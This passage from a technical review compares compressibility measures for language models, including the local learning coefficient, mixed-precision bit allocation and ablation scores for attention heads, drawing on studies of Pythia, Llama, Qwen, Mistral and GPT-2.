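The theorem describes an ideal code, and ordinary rounding is much cruder. To connect the two, Urdshals and colleagues offer a looser argument. A grid with spacing h divides weight space into small cubes, each with a volume of h^d. If a cube may be no larger than the acceptable region, the coarsest allowed grid has h^d ≈ ε^λ. The number of grid values per weight is proportional to 1/h, so

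bits per weight ≈ (λ/d)·log₂(1/ε)

At ε = 1/256, log₂(1/ε) is 8. Ignoring constants, a model with an LLC of d/2 needs 4 bits per weight, and one with an LLC of d/8 needs 1.

The argument's weak point is that a cube can match the volume of the low-loss region without matching its shape. In the network whose loss rises by w₁² alone, with both weights ranging from −1 to 1, the formula gives 2 bits per weight at ε = 1/256. But w₁ must stay within 1/16 of its trained value, which takes 16 steps, or 4 bits, while w₂ needs no bits. Rounding both weights equally finely therefore takes 4 bits each, twice the formula's figure. Only an uneven allocation reaches the average of 2, and even an uneven allocation would fail if the flat direction ran diagonally between the two weights. The argument therefore doesn't guarantee a close match between the LLC and uniform rounding in a real network, so finding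 one would be an empirical discovery.

### The test on Pythia

Urdshals and colleagues looked for such a match in Pythia, a family of language models all trained on the same text in the same order. Its developers released checkpoints, which are copies of each model from different points in training. The researchers tested models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, using checkpoints from steps 2,000 to 90,000. They excluded later checkpoints because the original training appeared to have become unstable.

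For each checkpoint, they rounded the weights to evenly spaced values between −m and m, moved weights outside that range to its nearest end, and chose the m that gave the lowest loss. They let the loss rise by at most 0.5 because it starts to climb steeply at about that point. To estimate the LLC, they ran four random walks of 100 or 200 steps from each checkpoint, which took about 3.5 hours on a high-end processor for the largest model.

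Checkpoints with a higher LLC needed more grid values. Over a large part of training, a straight line fitted each model's results with an R² of at least 0.98, so the line accounted for at least 98% of the variation. Stricter and looser limits gave similar curves. Other kinds of damage gave less tidy results:

- When they simplified the weight matrices by factorising them, models with a higher LLC mostly tolerated less simplification, but the trend flattened out late in the training of the largest model.
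- When they added noise in proportion to each weight's size, tolerance mostly fell as the LLC rose.
- When they added the same amount of noise to every weight, the pattern was more complicated, probably because the weights themselves changed in size during training.

The straight lines are weaker evidence for the theory than they appear, because the theory concerns errors close to zero and a rise of 0.5 is large. At ε = 0.5, log₂(1/ε) is only 1, so the formula gives λ/d bits per weight. The estimated LLCs were in the hundreds, so with 6.9 billion weights this is less than a ten-millionth of a bit per weight. The random walks raised the loss even more than the rounding did. Urdshals and colleagues set nβ to 30, so an LLC of 100 means the loss during the walk averaged 3.3 above the trained model's. They acknowledge that the estimates are unrealistic for large networks and depend on settings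 such as β, so they compare checkpoints only within a single model.

The formula also predicts a straight line for the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of grid values, but the fits use the number of grid values itself. Both relationships can look linear over a narrow range, but they can't both be linear over a wide one. The fits leave out some checkpoints, so the R² describes only the range where a line fits well.

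### Training time as a rival explanation

A more serious difficulty is that both quantities rise during training. Urdshals and colleagues report that the curves for the number of grid values over training look much like those for the LLC. Almost anything that grew steadily as Pythia trained would have produced a similar fit.

Compressibility does not always follow training time, though. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) measured rounding damage at hundreds of checkpoints from six open model projects. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-weight model, the damage from 4-bit rounding stayed roughly level through about 10 trillion tokens of training, then jumped when the developers began to lower the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each training step. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also trained their own small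 models on between 10 and 100 billion tokens. After the learning rate fell, rounding damaged all of these models by similar amounts, despite the tenfold difference in data.

The LLC might explain this result. Lau and colleagues found that training an image classifier with a higher learning rate gave it a lower LLC, and Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that higher learning rates made language models easier to round. But Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also found that the sum of the curvatures jumped along with the rounding damage, so curvature could explain the result equally well. Tracking the LLC while the learning rate falls would be a harder test than the one on Pythia, because compressibility changes sharply during that short stretch of training.

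These results also make it risky to treat poor compressibility as a sign of hidden complexity. Two of the small models reached a similar loss with different learning rates, and the one with the higher rate was easier to round. An auditor comparing a suspect model with a clean one would need to know how both were trained before drawing conclusions from a difference in compressibility.

### Complexity that falls during training

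A model's complexity can fall as training continues, so it does not merely follow training time. This happens in grokking, where a network first memorises its training examples while failing on new ones, then learns the general rule much later. DeMoss and colleagues studied grokking in small transformers that learned arithmetic modulo 113, in which numbers wrap around after 112 as hours do on a clock.

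They measured complexity by compressing the weights as far as they could while keeping the change in loss below 1. They replaced weight matrices with simpler approximations where this helped, rounded the remaining numbers and compressed the result with bzip2, an ordinary file compressor. The compressed file's size is an upper limit on the network's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces the simplified weights.

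The file grew as the networks memorised their examples and shrank as they learned the rule. Networks trained without pressure towards simplicity stayed complex and never learned the rule. Repeating the measurement with different limits on the loss gave a rate-distortion curve for each task, showing how large the file had to be at each level of damage. DeMoss and colleagues fitted these curves with a logarithm of the allowed damage, the same form as the LLC formula.

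Rounding alone gave files about twice as large. On the addition and subtraction tasks, it also failed to show the rise and fall for networks trained with weight decay, a standard method that keeps weights small. Some of the simplification lay in relationships between weights, which rounding each weight separately can't exploit. A network can therefore become much simpler without becoming noticeably more tolerant of rounding.

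Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, found a similar rise and fall in the LLC, averaged over 100 training runs of a two-layer network that learned addition modulo 53. The LLC peaked before the network generalised and then declined, although they estimated it from the training examples alone. The sum of the curvatures followed the LLC until the network had learned the rule, then rose while the LLC kept falling. They suggest that the network was losing unnecessary structure while the loss became more sharply curved along the directions it still used. Curvature and the LLC can therefore move in opposite directions, although the evidence so far comes from very small networks.

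### How much error an explanation may leave

All these measurements depend on a limit on the loss, and that limit determines which of a model's abilities count. Dmitry Vaintrob argues in *Dmitry's Koan* (2025) that any interpretation of a network likewise has to come with a statement of how much error it leaves unexplained.

He illustrates the point with two extremes. A table showing which words tend to follow each sequence of two or three words accounts for most of the improvement in loss between an untrained network and a large Llama model, yet nobody would say it explains Llama. At the other extreme, a complete account would have to include every accident of training that left a trace in the weights.

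Vaintrob argues that there is no clean line between memorised and general behaviour, even if we try to explain only what helps the model with text it has never seen. For example, if fans post a quotation from an obscure story a few dozen times, copies may end up in both the training data and the test data. Memorising the quotation then improves the test loss, although it is hardly a general ability.

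Vaintrob proposes making the limit explicit with what he calls natural degradation. A researcher would choose a loss somewhat higher than the model's own, use the random walk from LLC estimation to find nearby weights with that loss, and repeat an interpretability experiment on the degraded model. He expects the walk to destroy whatever takes up a lot of information for little benefit, so memorised passages should go first and general abilities last. He says loss may not be the best scale to use. It is a particular problem for fine-tuned models because fine-tuning changes the loss unpredictably.

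His argument matters for the Pythia test, where the limit of 0.5 allows a lot of damage. If an ability matters in one text out of 1,000, and losing it raises the loss on that text by 5, the average loss rises by only 0.005. A rounded model could lose 100 such abilities and still pass.

### From the whole model to its parts

A single figure for a model can't show where its complexity lies. An average of 2 bits per weight could mean that every weight needs 2 bits, or that half need 4 and the rest need none. The figure also depends on more than what the model has learned. When Cullen and colleagues made their networks wider, the final LLC grew in proportion to the width, even though networks of every width learned the same rule. Scherlis and Belrose measure a local volume by limiting KL divergence instead of loss. Their method needs fewer samples, but it also gives one number for the whole network.

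Letting only one component's weights vary gives an LLC for that component, as Wang and colleagues have done for attention heads. But the LLCs of the components need not add up to the LLC of the whole model. Suppose a signal passes through two weights in turn, and the network works as long as their product is 1. With both weights at 1, each has an LLC of ½ when it varies alone. Together they also have an LLC of ½, not 1, because a change in one can make up for a change in the other. If the product has to be 0 and both weights are 0, either can vary freely while the other stays at 0, so each has an LLC of 0, but together they have an LLC of ½.

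## Where language models need the most bits

Engineers who compress language models have to decide how many bits each part gets, even if the complexities of the parts don't simply add up. A model with 70 billion weights takes about 140 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per weight and 35 at 4 bits (Ichikawa, Kimura et al., *OneComp*, 2026). Below 4 bits, giving every part the same precision often seriously damages the model. Many methods therefore use mixed precision, which gives sensitive parts more bits and tolerant parts fewer. Engineers make the resulting maps of bit-widths to save memory, but the maps are also evidence of where a trained model needs precision.

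### How a method chooses the bits

A layer in most recent language models contains seven weight matrices. In attention, the query and key matrices compute relevance, the value matrix determines what information moves, and the output matrix writes the result back to the residual stream. In the MLP, the gate and up matrices read from the stream and the down matrix writes back to it.

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *GAMMA*, choose 2, 3 or 4 bits for each matrix in four steps:

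1. They round every matrix to each of the three bit-widths and keep all three versions.
2. They give each matrix three adjustable probabilities, one per version, and run the layer with the average of the versions, weighted by those probabilities.
3. They adjust the probabilities so that each layer's output stays close to the original model's, while a penalty holds the average number of bits at the target.
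4. An optimisation program picks one version of each matrix, aiming for the highest total probability that fits the budget.

In step 3, each layer gets the same input as in the original model, so the method measures damage within each layer but not how errors build up across layers.

Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, had a mean score of 81.2% on six benchmarks when its matrices were rounded to an average of 3 bits. It scored 76.3% when the same method rounded every matrix to 3 bits, and 82.0% before rounding. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gain over equal bit-widths was 0.7 points. That is too small to mean much, because Qwen3-32B scored slightly higher with every matrix rounded to 3 bits than at full precision.

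*ScaleBITS* (Li, Chou and colleagues, 2026) works on a much finer scale, choosing a bit-width for each block of 64 by 128 weights. It estimates a block's sensitivity by multiplying each weight's rounding error by the slope of the loss. Because the slope is close to zero at the trained weights, it measures the slope on an already rounded model. The search starts with every block at the same bit-width and gives extra bits to the most sensitive blocks until it uses up the bit budget. It then moves bits from the least sensitive blocks to the most sensitive, undoing any change that raises the loss.

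For Llama-3-8B at 3.1 bits per weight, the search gave a perplexity of 6.63, compared with 10.91 for equal bit-widths and 5.54 for the original model. The allocation of bits mattered even more at 2.1 bits per weight, where the perplexity was 11.8 with the search and about 300,000 without it.

### Maps that disagree

The two methods lead to opposite conclusions about the value matrix. HosseinpourFardi and colleagues produced a third map by scoring the matrices of Mistral-7B by the curvature of the error in each layer's attention.

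| Map | What the score measures | High precision | Low precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Error in each layer's output | Key | Value |
| Li and colleagues | Rise in the whole model's loss | Value | Query |
| HosseinpourFardi and colleagues | Error in attention | Query, key | Output, gate |

Yao and colleagues suggest that key matrices need precision because attention amplifies their errors. An attention head uses an exponential function to turn relevance scores into proportions, so an error that raises a token's score by 1 multiplies that token's share by about 2.7 before rescaling. An error in the value matrix changes the copied information only in proportion to the size of the error.

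Matrix size could also help explain the result. Groups of heads in Mistral-7B share their keys and values, which makes the key matrix a quarter of the size of the query matrix. An extra bit per weight therefore takes a quarter as much memory in the key matrix. Llama 3 and Qwen3 models share keys and values in the same way. But the value matrix is as small as the key matrix, so size can't explain why Yao and colleagues found the two at opposite extremes.

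The studies used different scores, rounding methods and block sizes, and any of these could explain the disagreement. Until someone varies them one at a time, a statement such as "value matrices need the most precision" describes the combination of matrix and compression method, not the matrix alone.

Maps of whole layers also need careful interpretation. When Li and colleagues rounded every block of Llama-3-8B to 3 bits, the sensitivity was concentrated in the second layer and the last. Qwen3-8B was also most sensitive near its first and last layers, but Gemma-2-9B showed a very different pattern. After the search redistributed the bits in Llama-3-8B, the average bit-width was still fairly even across layers, because the search had handled the two sensitive layers mostly by moving bits around within them. The fact that those two layers were unusual would not have been visible from the averages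 alone.

### A few critical weights

Li and colleagues found that the sensitive weights inside a matrix lie mostly in a few rows and columns. The slope and curvature of the loss for a weight both depend on the input to its column and on how strongly the loss responds to the output of its row. An unusually large input therefore makes its whole column sensitive, and an output that strongly affects the loss makes its whole row sensitive.

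Every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream uses the same numbered positions, and the most sensitive 1% of rows or columns tend to fall at the same positions in many layers. If a few positions in the stream carry large or influential values, every matrix connected to them will look sensitive there, whatever it computes.

Very few weights need high precision. When Li and colleagues capped every block at 4 bits, the results got worse. But allowing blocks to drop to 1 bit or even 0 made almost no difference, because enough blocks already tolerated low precision to free up bits for the sensitive ones. Li and colleagues also cite earlier work in which keeping 0.1% to 1% of the weights at full precision greatly reduced the damage from rounding the rest.

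The extreme case is a single "super weight". *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) showed that removing just one weight can severely disrupt a model with billions of them. Li and colleagues cite it as evidence that errors in a few critical weights can do disproportionate damage. These weights are important and also need precision, since the model tolerates neither their removal nor a large error in them. But if removing a weight damages nearly everything a model does, the damage reveals little about the weight's particular function.

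### When single measurements mislead

Most allocation methods score each component separately and add up the scores. HosseinpourFardi and colleagues found a case where this did much worse than giving every layer the same number of bits. They rounded the query, key and value matrices in the 12 layers of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and left everything else at full precision. Perplexity rose from 24.4 in the original model to 38.35 with 3 bits in every layer, and to 86.36 with the same average number of bits allocated by curvature.

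Any uneven allocation that averages exactly 3 bits must put at least one layer at 2 bits, which explains the failure. Rounding all 12 layers to 2 bits gave a perplexity of 5,138. In a repeat with different text, the allocator had assigned 2 bits to the first two layers. This looked like a good choice when the scores were added up, because the total did not reflect how steeply the damage rises at 2 bits or how errors in early layers affect all the later ones.

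HosseinpourFardi and colleagues also tried a more accurate score. They rounded one layer at a time to each bit-width and measured the KL divergence of the final predictions. An allocation based on these direct measurements gave a perplexity of 45.36, much better than allocations based on curvature scores but still worse than equal bit-widths. So a researcher could measure each component's precision needs perfectly, one at a time, and still mispredict what happens when all the components lose precision together.

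The same test on Mistral-7B had the opposite result. At an average of 3 bits, allocation by curvature gave a perplexity of 5.23, compared with 8.74 for equal bit-widths and 4.82 for the original model. But allocation by curvature failed again when all seven matrices in each layer were rounded. With an average of 4.3 bits, the allocator put six of the seven matrices in the first layer at 2 bits, and the model did worse than with 4 bits everywhere. Setting a minimum of 3 bits per matrix prevented the worst collapses.

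Li and colleagues rounded all of Gemma-2-9B to 3 bits, then restored one layer at a time to full precision and measured how much the loss fell. Scores calculated on the original model, from either slopes or curvature, did not rank the layers correctly. Scores calculated on the rounded model ranked them correctly but exaggerated the differences. How much a layer benefits from extra precision therefore depends on how precise the other layers are, and a ranking made on the original model can be wrong for the compressed one.

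### Matrix type and layer

HosseinpourFardi and colleagues then repeated the GPT-2 experiment on the MLPs, which have two matrices per layer. At an average of 3 bits, allocating by curvature again did worse than equal bit-widths, with a perplexity of 120.7 against 53.7. This time allocating by direct measurement did better than both, at 46.2, so unequal bit-widths could improve on equal ones, even though those chosen by curvature did not.

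At an average of 3.5 bits, allocating bits by direct measurement gave 4 bits to the matrix that takes in the residual stream and 3 to the matrix that writes back to it, in all 12 layers. Allocating by curvature gave more bits to later layers and resulted in a perplexity of 40.1, compared with 28.5 for direct measurement. HosseinpourFardi and colleagues suspect that the curvature scores partly reflected the size of the activity in the residual stream, which grows with depth. But when they corrected for this in Mistral-7B, the results got worse.

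They turned the simple pattern into a rule for Mistral-7B. It gives the gate and up matrices one bit more than the attention matrices and the down matrix one bit less, then makes small adjustments to meet the budget. The rule needs no measurement of the model at all. With a minimum of 3 bits per matrix, it gave these perplexities, each from a single run:

| Average bits | Rule by matrix type | Curvature |
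|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 7.88 | 7.51 |
| 4.5 | 6.93 | 7.16 |

Curvature was better at 3.5 bits and the rule was better at 4.5. But giving every matrix 4 bits produced a perplexity of 6.94, so the rule gained almost nothing from the extra half bit, and curvature gained nothing. Yao and colleagues got a similar result with HAWQ-V2, an older method that ranks components by average curvature. On Qwen3-8B at 3 bits, its allocation scored 75.2%, about a point lower than giving every component the same bit-width.

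These results weaken the case for using bit maps to find out what components do. If the best map depends only on a matrix's type, which is already clear from the model's design, it can't show how the MLP in layer 3 differs from the one in layer 9, although the two almost certainly do different things.

### Architecture or learned content

Yao and colleagues found that their maps hardly changed with the budget or with the calibration text, which is used to measure the damage. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when two maps are exactly proportional, was 0.9755 between maps made with budgets of 2.5 and 3 bits, and 0.9913 between maps made with two different collections of text. They conclude that each model has an intrinsic ranking of sensitivity that doesn't depend on the data.

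The cosine similarities make the maps look more alike than they are, because bit-widths are always positive and any two lists of similar positive numbers have a high cosine similarity. Suppose two maps each give 2 bits to a random half of the matrices and 4 bits to the other half. Their cosine similarity would be about 0.9 even though they are unrelated. With these bit-widths, a cosine similarity of 0.9913 is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.91, which is still a close match. If the bit-widths varied less than in this example, unrelated maps would have an even higher cosine similarity, and the reported figures would be weaker evidence of a match.

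HosseinpourFardi and colleagues provide more direct evidence for the conclusion about text. They calculated curvature scores for the attention matrices in GPT-2's layers from two collections of text, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.9995. The layers ranked in the same order in both sets, except for one neighbouring pair whose scores differed by less than 1%.

This stability has two possible explanations. The maps may reflect the architecture, since attention amplifies errors in keys, early layers affect everything after them, and some matrices get larger inputs than others. Or they may reflect general abilities, such as grammar, that the model uses on almost any English text. Both explanations predict nearly the same map for each collection in these studies, because all the collections were general-purpose text from the web or Wikipedia.

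Testing an untrained network with the same design would help to separate these explanations. If its map closely matched the trained model's, learned content could not be the explanation. The comparison would have to measure errors in the layers' outputs, as Yao and colleagues do, because an untrained network's predictions are already close to random, so rounding its weights barely changes its loss.

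Comparing models trained from different random starting points would also test whether precision needs reflect function, because the same function can end up in different heads in each model. If the heads performing that function had similar precision needs across models, wherever they were located, that would be good evidence that function matters. If precision needs instead stayed the same at each position while the functions moved, they would depend on position. This test requires measuring heads individually, since a single number per matrix averages over all the heads in a layer.

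### Using a task to choose the weights

We can also turn the question around and ask whether interpretability methods predict which weights need precision. Xiao, Sung and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Circuit Quantization*, adapted a technique called attribution patching. The original technique compares a component's activity on two inputs, then multiplies the difference by the slope of the loss to estimate how much that component matters. Xiao and colleagues compare a weight before and after rounding instead. Their score for a weight is

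size of the weight × size of the slope × size of the rounding error

They calculate the score on examples of a particular task, average it over the examples, and keep the highest-scoring weights at 16 bits, typically about 0.35% of them. They round the rest with GPTQ, which adjusts later columns to compensate for errors in earlier ones.

If a weight of 0.30 rounds to 0.53 and the slope is 0.5, the score is 0.30 × 0.5 × 0.23, or about 0.035. A weight that already lies on the grid scores zero, however important it is, because rounding doesn't change it.

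The score combines an estimate of the damage from rounding the weight (the slope times the rounding error) with an estimate of the damage from deleting it (the slope times the weight's size). Xiao and colleagues tested each part separately on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25% and the original model scores 66.5%.

| Weights kept at 16 bits | Accuracy, others at 2 bits | Accuracy, others at 3 bits |
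|---|---|---|
| None (GPTQ alone) | 26.8% | 56.3% |
| Largest weights | 33.0% | 59.8% |
| Highest empirical Fisher | 41.8% | 62.2% |
| Highest estimated damage from rounding | 47.8% | 63.2% |
| Highest estimated damage from deletion | 47.9% | 63.3% |
| Highest full score | 49.2% | 63.9% |

The full score clearly beats the simple rule of keeping the largest weights, especially at 2 bits. Its lead over the empirical Fisher is 7 points at 2 bits but less than 2 at 3 bits. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the method scored 36.1% at 2 bits, while the best competing method scored 20.1%. At 3 bits the two were within a point of each other, a gap smaller than the variation between runs.

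Choosing which weights to protect by the estimated damage from deleting them alone worked as well as choosing by the estimated damage from rounding alone, even though the deletion estimate doesn't account for how far rounding moves a weight. This supports the idea that important weights are the ones that need precision, at least among individual weights at very low bit-widths. But both estimates use the slope, which on its own reached 42.7% at 2 bits, so some agreement was inevitable.

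Choosing weights with examples from the right task also helped. Xiao and colleagues tested models on the humanities questions in MMLU after calibrating them with three kinds of text:

| Calibration text | Full score, 2 bits | Full score, 3 bits | GPTQ alone, 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities questions | 48.0% | 60.2% | 51.2% |
| Science and engineering questions | 37.6% | 59.9% | 44.9% |
| Wikipedia articles | 31.2% | 56.5% | 41.7% |

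Unlike the comparisons of general text, this gain seems to suggest that different tasks need precision in different weights, but much of it could come from better compensation for rounding errors. Xiao and colleagues use GPTQ for most of the weights, and GPTQ alone gained even more from the humanities questions at 3 bits. GPTQ gives every weight the same number of bits and uses the calibration text only to decide how to compensate for rounding errors. Comparing the sets of weights that the score selects for each task would test directly whether the tasks need precision in different weights.

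They also use "circuit" more loosely than is usual in interpretability, defining a weight circuit as a set of weights associated with performance on a task. The score can find such a set without showing how the weights work together.

### Protecting a known circuit

In interpretability, a circuit usually means the set of heads and neurons that produce a particular behaviour. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitKIT, software for finding circuits and using them to modify a model. To compress a model, CircuitKIT ranks attention and MLP components by their importance to the circuit, keeps the highest-ranked at their original precision and rounds the others.

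Seth and colleagues set up a comparison with two alternatives that use the same number of bits. One rounds everything equally, and the other protects components chosen at random. The random choice is the more informative control because mixed precision can beat equal rounding for reasons unrelated to the circuit. Only a lead over randomly chosen components would show that the circuit had identified where precision was needed. They present their compression study as an illustration of what the toolkit can do, not as a general ranking of the methods.

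The answer could also depend on how researchers find the circuit. Seth and colleagues ran six discovery methods on GPT-2 with a well-studied task in which the model completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier research had identified 15 attention heads as mostly responsible for the model's performance on this task. Three methods based on attribution patching each recovered between 60% and 67% of those heads. Another method, contextual decomposition, recovered none of them and selected mostly MLPs, but its circuit reproduced the model's behaviour well on both tests. Two engineers who each protected the circuit for this task could therefore keep almost entirely different parts of the model at full precision if they used different discovery methods.

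## Information measures and ablation compared on the same components

Testing whether a component's need for precision matches its importance requires a reliable measure of importance. Most researchers use ablation, but ablation scores also depend on how they measure it, so when the precision and ablation results disagree, either could be wrong.

### What ablation can miss

Redundancy can make a component look unimportant when it is ablated alone. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give an example in which two parts have strengths a and b, both equal to 1, and the output is a + b − ab. Setting either strength to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero reduces it to 0. Interpretability researchers call an attention head that can stand in for another a backup head. *Start Making Sense(s)*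 (2025) describes a similar pair of heads in Pythia-14M, a very small language model. Partway through training, removing both did much more damage than removing either alone.

The score also depends on what replaces the component's output. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average and its departure from that average on the current input. Mean ablation removes only the departure, while zero ablation removes both. If later layers rely on the average as a fixed offset, zero ablation does damage unrelated to the current input.

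A few examples can also dominate the result. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that masking a head occasionally causes a huge rise in loss on a handful of texts. To limit this effect, the method divides the texts into three or five groups, scores the head on each and takes the median. Without this step, the ranking of heads was less stable. Most heads in the middle layers scored close to zero, so there was little difference to rank them by.

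### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson designed optimal ablation to reduce the harm from spoofing, where the replacement gives later layers wrong information about the input. They replace the component's output with the same constant for every input, chosen to keep the model's predictions as close as possible to the original ones. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 on half of the inputs and 4 on the other half. Its mean is 2, a value that the later layers never received during training. Optimal ablation can use 0, 4 or any other number that does less harm than the mean. Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent.

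They prove that no replacement chosen without information about the input can do less damage than optimal ablation. The expected damage from a random replacement is the average of the damage each possible value would do as a constant, so it can't be lower than the damage from the best constant. Any damage beyond that of optimal ablation must therefore come from spoofing.

Li and Janson tested GPT-2 on the name-completion task from the previous section. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation. They also compared each method with counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement from a matching sentence with different names. Rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation with counterfactual ablation was 0.91 for optimal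 ablation, 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and 0.59 for zero ablation.

The weak result for zero ablation is awkward for research on precision, because the bit-allocation formulas correspond most closely to that form of ablation.

### Zeroing the wrong numbers

An ablation can also fail because of a programming error. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) audited some existing code for removing heads from GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. Each layer joins the outputs of its heads end to end, then multiplies the result by an output matrix that mixes them. To remove a head, the code has to zero that head's stretch of numbers before the mixing. The audited code zeroed a stretch of the same length afterwards, when every number already contained contributions from all 12 heads.

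Huang compared the faulty and corrected versions on a copying task, in which the model is given four words, then the first three again, and has to produce the fourth. Across all 144 heads, the effects measured by the two versions had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. On DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the correlation was 0.001. The faulty version still changed the model's predictions, so its results would not have looked obviously wrong.

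The corrected ranking was stable, with a rank correlation of 0.974 between two halves of the examples. Huang picked the top five heads using one half and tested them on the other. Removing one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.03 for a random head.

Huang then removed these heads during simple addition to test whether they were specific to copying. GPT-2 got every sum wrong even with the heads intact, so the test used the log-probability of the right answer instead of accuracy. Removing the heads hurt copying somewhat more than addition, but removing random heads often produced as large a difference (p = 0.078, and p = 0.274 in a larger repeat). Although the measure of the heads' importance was accurate and repeatable, it didn't establish what they were for.

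### How small a component ablation can measure

Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, tested whether importance scores repeat on different data. The test used a reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights on school math problems. Mishra scored each group of MLP neurons by how much removing it raised the loss on the written reasoning, then compared the rankings from two separate halves of the data.

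| Neurons per group | Rank correlation between halves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.059 |
| 3 | −0.366 |
| 30 | 0.367 |
| 100 | 0.781 |

The median effect of removing a single neuron was about a quarter of the smallest effect that Mishra could distinguish from numerical rounding. In each of 50 groups of 100 neurons, the individual effects summed to a decrease in loss, but removing the whole group increased the loss in 45 of the 50.

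These figures limit how well any other measure could agree with ablation. By a standard statistical rule, a perfect measure of importance would correlate with a noisy one at about the square root of the correlation between repeated runs of the noisy one. That limit is 0.24 for single neurons and 0.88 for groups of 100. A low correlation between precision needs and the ablation scores of single neurons would therefore be almost no evidence that precision and importance differ.

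The choice of which tokens to score matters even for whole heads. A model that has written out its reasoning has usually stated the answer already, so its loss on the final answer is close to zero. Mishra removed the lowest-ranked 12% to 13% of heads in two 1.5-billion-weight models, ranking them either by their effect on the final answer or by their effect on the reasoning. Accuracy fell 28 to 32 points more with the final-answer ranking. The results for two larger models varied too much to settle the question.

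Mishra also ranked heads by the size of their weights, which is one of the two factors in the bit-allocation formula. In the reasoning model, removing the 40 of 336 heads with the smallest weights reduced accuracy from 63% to about 1%, whereas removing the 40 that mattered least to the reasoning halved it. Weight size alone was therefore a very poor guide to importance.

### The complexity of single attention heads

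Wang and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of an information measure with both ablation and function. They studied a small transformer with two layers of eight attention heads each, no MLPs and about 3 million weights. They estimated the LLC (the number of extra bits needed to halve an already small error) for each head's weights alone, and called this a weight-refined LLC. They could also refine it by data. For example, measuring the loss on code instead of general text shows how much information in the head's weights matters for code.

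They sorted the heads into types according to what each one does:

- Previous-token heads attend to the token just before the current one.
- One head attends mostly to the current token itself.
- Induction heads look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it then.
- Multigram heads memorise common sequences of tokens, sometimes with gaps, such as "prevent … from".

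Wang and colleagues then ran ordinary clustering algorithms on the curves showing how each head's LLC changed during training. The algorithms had no information about the head types, but the clusters largely matched those types. In the second layer, the two induction heads separated cleanly from the six multigram heads.

The LLCs also made sense as description lengths, since a long list of phrases takes more bits to write down than a simple rule does. The multigram heads in the second layer had higher LLCs than the induction heads, and those that had memorised more sequences tended to have higher LLCs. One multigram head with a relatively low LLC specialised in closing brackets, which takes a simple rule.

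This is good evidence that an information measure can reflect function, though it is limited to 16 heads. Wang and colleagues say they could not have grouped the heads confidently from their final LLCs without the training history. They chose the number of clusters by eye, because the usual statistical criteria worked badly with so few heads. But clusters fitted to one training run mostly carried over to three others with different random starting weights.

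The two induction heads had almost the same LLC on general text, but one had a clearly higher LLC on code. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head specialised in patterns common in code. When they ablated each head, the predictions that worsened most for the suspected code specialist did contain more punctuation and other syntax than those for the other head.

The LLC also led them to discover a change of role. They measured the LLC on predictions from a one-layer model, which had learned only simple sequences. Partway through training, this LLC decreased in the first layer's multigram heads, suggesting that they were ceasing to handle simple phrases. Ablation confirmed this for one head, which at first helped to complete words such as "Fitzgerald" but by the end of training helped a second-layer head to match nested brackets.

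### Where the LLC and ablation disagree

Wang and colleagues also scored the heads by zero, mean and resample ablation. They describe the heads' final ranking under resample ablation as "very close" to their ranking by final LLC, but they don't give a correlation. If the match is as close as they say, the heads with the most information in their weights were also mostly the ones whose removal hurt performance the most.

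The two measures differed more during training. Head 0:0, in the first layer, had much higher ablation scores than the other multigram heads, which made it seem like a separate type. Its LLC curve was higher than theirs but had a similar shape. Early in training, this head spread its attention over the spaces between words, and it later became an ordinary multigram head. Ablation showed this temporary role more clearly, while the LLC was a better indication of what the head would become. By contrast, the current-token head and one of the induction heads stood out more clearly in their LLCs than in their ablation scores.

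Curvature is the more relevant measure for precision, because most bit-allocation methods use it, but it gave noisier results. Wang and colleagues estimated each head's Hessian trace, the sum of the curvatures of all its weights. They drew vectors v whose entries were randomly 1 or −1 and averaged vᵀHv, where H is the head's Hessian. The terms for pairs of different weights cancel on average, leaving the sum of the curvatures. The final order of the heads was again similar to the order under resample ablation, and the curves partly separated the types of head. But one induction head looked much like the multigram heads, and on code the curves were too noisy to interpret. The Hessian trace does need less tuning than the LLC.

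Fisher information was harder to estimate because the model had to generate new text at every checkpoint. Wang and colleagues measured the Fisher trace, the sum of the Fisher information of the weights, only for the whole model. It roughly followed the Hessian trace, so they did not study it further. We therefore can't tell from their study whether Fisher information would rank the heads in the same order as ablation.

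*Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on the same kind of small transformer, suggests that agreement about whole heads doesn't extend to single predictions. Baker and colleagues calculated a head's "susceptibility", which is how its average rise in loss under small weight changes would shift if a particular token in a particular context became slightly more common in the data. Patterns in the susceptibilities distinguished induction heads from multigram heads. But a head's susceptibility for a token correlated very little with how much worse the model predicted that token after the head was ablated. Baker and colleagues take this as a sign that susceptibilities contain new information, but it also means that ablation scores can't easily confirm them.

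### Fisher information in a larger model

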